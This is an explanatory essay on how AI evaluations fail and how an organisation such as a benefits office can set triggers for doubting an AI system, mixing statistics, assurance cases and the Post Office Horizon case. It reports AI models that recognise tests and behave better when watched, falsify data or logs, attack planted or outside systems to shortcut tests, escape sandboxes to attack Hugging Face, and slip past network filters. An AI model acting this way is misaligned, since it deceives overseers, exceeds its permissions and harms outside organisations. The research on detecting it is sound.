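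OpenAI's obvious interest in the higher score doesn't make the lower one the true one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two harnesses can mislead. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although these came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

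An office comparing suppliers should ask which test software produced each score. Before trusting their own trial, staff can run 50 questions through both the test software and the live system to see whether the answers differ.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Researchers usually measure it by having another model search the first model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

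In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines where in training these remarks came from. The tests measured alignment, roughly whether a model does what its developers intend. During one stage of training that aimed only at making o3 more capable, the share of responses to those tests that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stage included no alignment tests.

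Newer models more often mention that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo, which found such remarks in 50.6% of Astra's responses at maximum reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra often recognised them. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

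Some arithmetic shows why Apollo is cautious. Suppose the office's agent breaks its payment limit in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, staff will measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.1%. In this worst case,

real failure rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

Nobody knows what share of tests models recognise, so staff have no established figure to use. The rate at which a model remarks on being tested is only a lower bound, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases,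 down from 11.0%. Someone who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. Asking afterwards can also mislead, because the question itself may suggest to the model that it was being tested.

A drop in a model's remarks about being evaluated is therefore ambiguous. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3, in a scenario that tempted it to falsify a log, did so in 95.2% of cases late in that stage of training and in 0.7% after the remaining training. The share of cases in which it reasoned about how the scenario might be graded or monitored fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well or to stop mentioning that it might be watched, and OpenAI is still working on how to distinguish these explanations.

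Tools that read a model's internal activity may not reliably reveal whether it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and never to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of tool that read internal activity, and none predicted the symbol consistently better than chance. The experiment is limited because the model mostly reacted to exam-style questions. With the standard prompt, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of multiple-choice questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to a well-known set of harmful requests and in 14.8% of ordinary conversations.

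The internal signs do mean something. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models mentioned tests more often after experimenters pushed their internal activity towards the pattern typical of tests. But the effect was strong in one model and weak in a larger model from the same family, so one can't reliably infer what a model recognises from what it writes, or the reverse.

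Another approach is to build the test from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its programming agent, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each continue from there with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. References to a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the tasks and in Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. The test awareness that Astra expressed therefore doesn't explain its better record, though unexpressed awareness still could.

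None of these measurements can establish that a model would behave as well if it were sure nobody was testing it. METR found the overt cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour, and says that much cleaner results from a future model could increase its concern. That is reasonable, but it means that neither good nor bad results can settle the matter. For an office, the most useful check is to compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in randomly chosen live tasks. If the agent breaks its limit in 0.1% of tests and 2% of live tasks, staff know that the test understates the failure rate, whatever the reason.

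### Tests that leak into the world

People who run a test also assume that nothing the model does can affect anything outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. METR's report in August described supposedly isolated agents that exchanged messages and joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test would score them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

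A leak also makes the score unreliable, because a model that can reach the outside world may find the answers there. After the incident, OpenAI tested whether models would take this kind of shortcut. It gave them extremely hard security problems and planted an easier route to the answer in a neighbouring system that they had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted system in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI notes that the test used only two planted systems in one type of task, so it provides limited evidence about other settings.

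The same system card includes less reassuring results from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute simulated a security test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but two attacks in 500 would still be too many if the projects were real.

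Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it thought so. The Institute is investigating this, and notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

A simple check before any agent test is to have a person try to get out of the test environment using exactly the access the agent will have. The network should block outside connections by default, and software should record every attempt to make one. If the test agent has a working password for the office's real payment system, telling it not to use the password isn't enough.

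### When the grader is wrong

Tests can produce thousands of answers, so another AI model often grades them. Suppose the grader catches 80% of wrong answers but also marks 3% of right ones wrong. If 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, it will flag 160 wrong answers and 294 right ones, giving a measured error rate of 4.5% when the real rate is 2%. If the system's supplier then halves the real rate to 1%, the grader will flag 80 wrong answers and 297 right ones, so the measured rate only falls to 3.8%.

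Staff can correct for this if they know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake:

real rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the first batch, (4.54% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%) gives 2%. If the result is negative, the false alarm rate in that batch was lower than staff thought, and the real failures are too few for this grader to measure.

The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%, so even rare false alarms matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor catches 80% of serious misbehaviour and wrongly flags one harmless task in 2,000, or 0.05%. About 27 of the 34 flags would then be false. Correcting for both errors would give about 9 serious cases for Astra and 57 for Sol, so Astra would have 85% fewer than Sol instead of 53% fewer. With no false alarms, the corrected figures would be about 43 and 91, and the difference would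 still be 53%. A grader's false alarms can therefore make two models look more alike than they are, and make both look worse.

To show that its false alarm rate is below 0.05%, a grader would have to check about 6,000 harmless tasks without raising a single flag, by the same arithmetic as for clean samples. If there are only a few dozen flags, it is much easier to have a person read them all. Planted failures can again show how many failures the grader misses.

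Two graders who work separately can also catch problems the other misses. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers named lax tests, which accept bad fixes, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. The agents found the same broad kinds of problem, but relying on them alone would have made lax tests seem less than half as common.

### What to do with an unexpected score

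People tend to investigate disappointing scores and celebrate good ones. Both need the same checks, because GPT-5.2's success on 31 nearly impossible problems was as much a warning sign as Sol's score of 7.8%. The checks below begin with the one most likely to locate the fault.

1. Read the transcripts. Twenty failures and twenty successes, from the question to the last action, will often reveal a cause that no statistic would, as they did for OpenAI with ARC-AGI-3.
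2. Check the answer key. Someone who hasn't seen it should answer the questions behind the surprise, using the current edition of the handbook.
3. Look for shortcuts and leaks in the logs, such as opened answer files, outside connections or details that the question didn't contain. If there are any, close them and run those questions again. If the agent reached a real system, stop the test and tell whoever owns that system.
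4. Run the questions through the live system as well as the test software. If the results differ, change one setting at a time until the cause is clear.
5. Mark a random sample by hand, including answers that the grader passed, and correct the measured rate.
6. Compare the result with random checks of live work, in case the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Suppose the office's nightly score on its 200 fixed questions drops from 98% to 91% in April, which is 14 more failures. The supplier may have changed the model for the worse, or the answer key may be wrong. A caseworker reads the failures and sees that ten of the new ones give an earnings limit of £125, while the key has £120. She checks the new edition of the handbook, which gives £125, so those ten answers are right and the key is out of date. Correcting the key raises the score to 96% and leaves her four new failures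 to explain.

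## Writing triggers down in advance and acting on them

The four failures that the caseworker can't explain may be bad luck or the start of a real problem. Most people at the office would prefer bad luck, because the system has shortened the telephone queues and switching it off would bring them back. They can also easily find an innocent explanation, such as a new reviewer who marks harshly or a month of unusually hard questions. Such explanations are often right, which makes it easy to accept a wrong one.

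The office can protect itself by deciding in advance what will count as a trigger and what will happen next. Before any alarm, the office can choose a threshold of 3 for the monitoring chart as a compromise between fast detection and few false alarms. Once the total has reached 3.23, the manager knows that a higher threshold would spare her an unpleasant week. If staff raise the threshold to 4 every time the chart reaches 3, their real threshold is 4, and they will take about 1.2 weeks longer to notice that errors have doubled.

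*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem among AI developers. Psychologists distinguish reasoning to reach an accurate judgment from reasoning to reach a particular one. A developer that has to argue that its own system is safe may slip into the second kind, for example by testing for a dangerous ability with a task that is unlikely to reveal it.

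A rule written in advance can also turn out to be wrong, so somebody needs the power to override it. At the office, that should be someone who doesn't run the service, and she should have to record her reasons for overriding it.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, with its evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated setting. The office's main claim could be that at most 2% of the system's answers to claimants contain an error that matters. That depends on several smaller claims: staff chose the trial questions at random, reviewers caught most errors, the system has not changed since the trial, and its copy of the handbook is current. Next to each claim, the office lists the evidence for it and any defeaters.

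Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends searching systematically for defeaters and recording how each one was handled, much as safety engineers log hazards. It also suggests writing a countercase, an argument for the opposite of the main claim. At the office, someone would argue as well as she can that more than 2% of the answers are wrong.

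An investigation of a defeater can end in several ways:

| Result | Effect on the claim | Example: the handbook copy may be out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The claim stands | The copy matches the published edition |
| Sustained | The claim is unsupported or false until someone changes the system or the argument | The copy is last year's |
| Unresolved | The claim is unsupported | Nobody can tell which edition the search program uses |
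| Accepted as residual doubt | The claim stands, and someone accepts the remaining risk in writing | Amendments reach the copy a day late |

Only minor doubts belong in the last row. If a serious doubt remains and nobody can reduce it, the case has failed.

When a smaller claim is unsupported, every claim that depends on it is also unsupported, up to the main one. These claims may still be true, because an undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false.

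Small doubts about the steps in an argument also add up. Barrett and colleagues examine an argument that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. Three steps have to work, including noticing the attack within a day and shutting the system down within a day of learning that it is unsafe. They give the three steps illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If the steps are independent, all three will work only 43% of the time. To be 95% confident in this part of the argument, which has seven components, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They note that an argument with several independent lines of evidence for the same claim might do better.

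They also had 50 copies of the model GPT-4o-mini play experts and estimate how likely various doubts were to hold up. The panel gave a 67% chance to the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut their systems down. Ten repeats gave similar figures, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because the panel was all one model. The doubt is reasonable, and it applies to the office too.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team first look for defeaters itself, then ask colleagues who didn't work on the case, then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the defence lawyer's bias is acceptable because a prosecutor argues the other side. One outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, and a participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not expecting the system to be safe.

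An assurance case can still become paperwork that nobody understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would follow if part of it changed, but they have not yet tried out these tests. The office's manager could start by saying, without notes, which finding would make her stop relying on the system.

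### Recording a defeater

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a standard form for recording defeaters. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 things that a good record should contain, and arranged them under six questions. A shortened card for the office might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | The claim that the system uses the current handbook |
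| Why does it matter? | An old copy removes support from every answer about a changed rule |
| Who raised it? | A caseworker with experience of the earnings rules |
| When does it arise? | Every April, and whenever the department amends a paragraph |
| Where does it apply? | The search program, and answers that cite amended paragraphs |
| How does the office deal with it? | Software compares edition numbers every night, but may miss amendments that arrive by letter |

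The card also has a version, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. A problem can remain after it is marked "mitigated". In one of the two worked examples, the timing of a DNA circuit could drift, and the status is "mitigated" even though the circuit is still sensitive to temperature and ageing chemicals.

Writing a card forces people to be specific. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." So far they have supported the cards only with worked examples and have not studied how well other people use them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people record many trivial doubts and leave out serious ones to make a case look thorough.

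The form has a field for who identified the defeater, but none for who must act if it comes back. The cards are meant to include triggers for re-evaluation, yet neither worked example gives a measurement at which someone has to reopen the question. An office that uses the cards should add both the field and the measurement.

### Triggers for the benefits office

The office's list of triggers can fit on one page. This version covers the assumptions that matter most:

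| Assumption | Trigger | Scope of doubt | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handbook supports the answer | The cited paragraph doesn't contain the figure in the answer | That answer | Hold it until someone has checked it | Duty caseworker |
| The handbook copy is current | The department publishes an amendment | Answers about the amended rule since it took effect | Update the copy and recheck those answers | Handbook editor |
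| The system has not changed | The supplier announces a new model, or the one-letter test detects a change | All answers since the change | Run the 200 fixed questions that day | Systems manager |
| At most 2% of answers are wrong | The monitoring chart reaches 3 | All answers since its total was last zero | Read the errors, then check 300 more answers | Head of quality |
| The marking is accurate | Two caseworkers disagree on more than 5% of a shared sample | The test, and every figure based on it | Have a third caseworker mark the sample blind | Head of quality |
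| Nobody has tampered with the inputs | An uploaded document changes a limit or a payment | Answers that used uploads, and all the agent's payments | Switch off uploads and payments | Security officer |

A trigger may call into question one answer, a class of answers, the whole system or the test. Choosing this scope of doubt in advance matters because a narrow scope takes less work, so people may default to it once the trigger occurs. For example, after a complaint about one wrong earnings limit, someone may correct that answer without checking who else received the same figure.

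Triggers can fail without anyone noticing. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose battery is sufficient for the flight unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. Similarly, the office's chart could stay low because staff were too busy to check any answers. Making fewer than 100 random checks in a week should therefore be a trigger too.

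### Responding to the monitoring alarm

With the chart's alarm threshold set at 3, staff should expect about two false alarms a year. If the error rate really rises once a year, only about one alarm in three is real, so the first steps after an alarm should take little effort.

The head of quality starts by reading the errors that caused the alarm. Eight of the ten concern earnings, which proves little because more than half of the office's errors do so even in a normal month. But seven of those eight answers leave out an exception in the handbook. The systems manager's log shows that 2.6 weeks ago a colleague shortened the passages the search program gives the model. The exceptions usually come at the end of a paragraph, so the model no longer receives them.

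If the cause were less obvious, staff would check 300 fresh answers and treat the alarm as real if they found nine or more errors. They would wrongly dismiss the alarm about 15% of the time if the true error rate were 4%, and wrongly confirm it about as often if the rate were 2%.

The systems manager restores the old setting that afternoon, but the office has sent about 6,000 answers in the meantime. At a 4% error rate, about 240 of them are wrong, 120 more than the default allowed. Rechecking all 6,000 would take 500 hours. If 600 of them concern earnings and all the extra errors are there, 186 of those 600 are wrong (31%), compared with 54 of the other 5,400 (1%). With reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the two groups compare like this:

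| Answers rechecked | Hours at 5 minutes each | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 600 about earnings | 50 | about 149 |
| 5,400 others | 450 | about 43 |

If a late correction prevents a £200 loss rather than a £400 one, a £5 check is worth its cost when the chance of error is above about 3%. That justifies rechecking all the earnings answers and none of the others. Caseworkers should begin with claimants who are about to start a job, because a correction can still change what they do.

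The office could also have the repaired system answer the 6,000 questions again and compare the new answers with the old ones. Caseworkers would then read only the cases where a figure or an entitlement had changed. This would probably find most of the 120 extra errors quickly, but it would miss any answer the system got wrong both times.

By the time an alarm goes off, some claimants will owe money because of a wrong answer. The office should decide before then whether to reclaim the money, because afterwards it will know how much forgiving the debts would cost, and that may influence its view of what is fair.

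### Relying on the system again

After the repair, staff can test whether the fault is gone by checking 50 new answers about earnings, which takes about four hours. The fault raised the error rate for these answers from 11% to 31%, so staff could decide that the repair worked if they find nine errors or fewer. This rule has less than a 5% chance of being wrong, whether or not the fault is gone.

Showing that the overall error rate is below 2% takes much more evidence. At 95% confidence, the first 149 random checks after the repair must all be clean. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would pass this test only 22% of the time. A system that had returned to its old rate of exactly 2% would fail it 95% of the time, so the test requires better evidence than the office ever had for its default.

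To allow a second attempt and keep the total risk of wrongly accepting a 2% error rate at 5%, staff need 183 clean checks in each attempt.

A more practical plan is to restore reliance in stages. Caseworkers answer earnings questions until the 50 checks are done, and then the system answers them again under close review. The main claim stays "unsupported" in the assurance case until a larger sample, which can include a few errors, supports it. The manager may keep the service running in the meantime, but she should record that she is accepting this risk.

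### Overreacting and underreacting

People can also lose trust in a good system too easily. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. In one experiment, participants forecast how well business students would do, then chose whether to use their own forecasts or a statistical model's to earn money. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose the model, although it was more accurate than they were.

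Seeing an algorithm make errors seems to put people off using it, but people don't avoid algorithms in general. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting caseworkers edit the system's answers before they go out might similarly stop them from abandoning it after a bad week, though some edits would introduce new errors.

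Overreacting to the office's alarm could do as much harm as ignoring it. Suppose telephone staff give wrong answers to 4% of callers, whatever the topic. If the manager ignores the alarm, the faulty system will keep giving claimants about 400 wrong answers a month, 310 of them about earnings. If she switches the system off and sends everyone to the telephone line, they will also get about 400. If she sends only the earnings questions there, they will get about 130.

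### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains triggers for developers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement was due to start on 2 August 2026.

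Developers that sign the code must write a framework for managing serious risks. They must reassess it every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. Such grounds include serious incidents or near misses, safeguards that have become less effective, and models with new abilities or tendencies. Incidents with other companies' similar models also count.

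Each model also has its own risk report. The code, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. A developer can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable comparison model. Every update must include a changelog that explains what changed and why, so a developer can't quietly rewrite its report.

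The code also sets deadlines for a first report to the authorities after a serious incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly may report long after the incident and still meet the deadline.

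Under the code's preferred way of assigning responsibility, the executive who monitors risk must not also run the research or products that create it. Likewise, the benefits office's head of quality should not report to the manager whose target is shorter telephone queues.

The main weakness is that the developer usually decides whether it has "reasonable grounds" and whether a change is "material". This is hard to avoid in rules for models that don't exist yet. But a developer could add precise triggers of its own, such as a particular test score.

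### Developers' own rules and the 2026 pauses

An organization can also change a precise trigger before it is met. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the pledge was most valuable when competition made pausing hard, and the new exception covers that situation.

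A trigger can lead to restrictions rather than a complete stop. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted external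 cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

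These pauses show that developers will sometimes stop expensive work after an incident. The decisions to end them are harder to judge, because two weeks passing doesn't show that anything is fixed, and outsiders can't check whether a company is "confident". OpenAI's earlier pause of its long-running model came closer to a proper test, because the company replayed past failures against the new safeguards before it restored access.

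### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

By default, English criminal courts presume that computer evidence is reliable unless someone shows otherwise. The Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors to show first that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended doing so. The article cites the criticism that the Commission wrongly believed that operators could see most computer errors and had caused most of them.

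The Post Office had argued for the repeal. It introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999 and began prosecuting sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, over shortfalls that Horizon reported. It secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The Post Office knew that Horizon had faults that a sub-postmaster could not see, but it didn't disclose them to the defendants, who could overturn the presumption only with evidence that the Post Office held.

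The stories of seven sub-postmasters that Computer Weekly published in 2009 were triggers for doubting Horizon, but a court did not establish that the system was unreliable until 2019. By then, the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to prevent sub-postmasters from proving it, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The case is a clear example of why the organisation that depends on a system shouldn't be the only one that decides whether to doubt it.

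When Parliament overturned about 900 Horizon convictions at once in 2024, it decided how many cases the doubts about Horizon should cover. A similar decision is still in dispute for Capture, an earlier program that some sub-postmasters used in the 1990s. Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had also caused shortfalls. Campaigners want Parliament to overturn the Capture convictions too. In early 2026, the government still wanted the 29 people prosecuted to appeal individually, and pointed out that more than 100 Horizon appeals had succeeded before Parliament acted.

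The government has a point, because some of the 29 convictions may rest on other evidence. But the finding about Capture undermines the evidence for every conviction that depended on the program's figures. Individual appeals work best for people who can show what went wrong in their own accounts, and few are likely to have kept their records for over 25 years.

Doubt can also spread to other organisations. The UK's benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support. Its review of those cases was still moving slowly in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

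The presumption lets courts get through far more cases than they could if they had to hear evidence about every cash machine and telephone record. As of October 2025, the government had consulted on changing the law but had not changed it. A middle course would be to keep the presumption for routine records and drop it when the other side raises a specific doubt, unless whoever runs the system discloses its known faults.

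The benefits office could adopt the same rule without waiting for Parliament. If a claimant says the system gave her a figure of £150, staff should look up the answer she received and tell her about any unresolved reason to doubt it. She shouldn't have to prove that the system was wrong when only the office can see the records.
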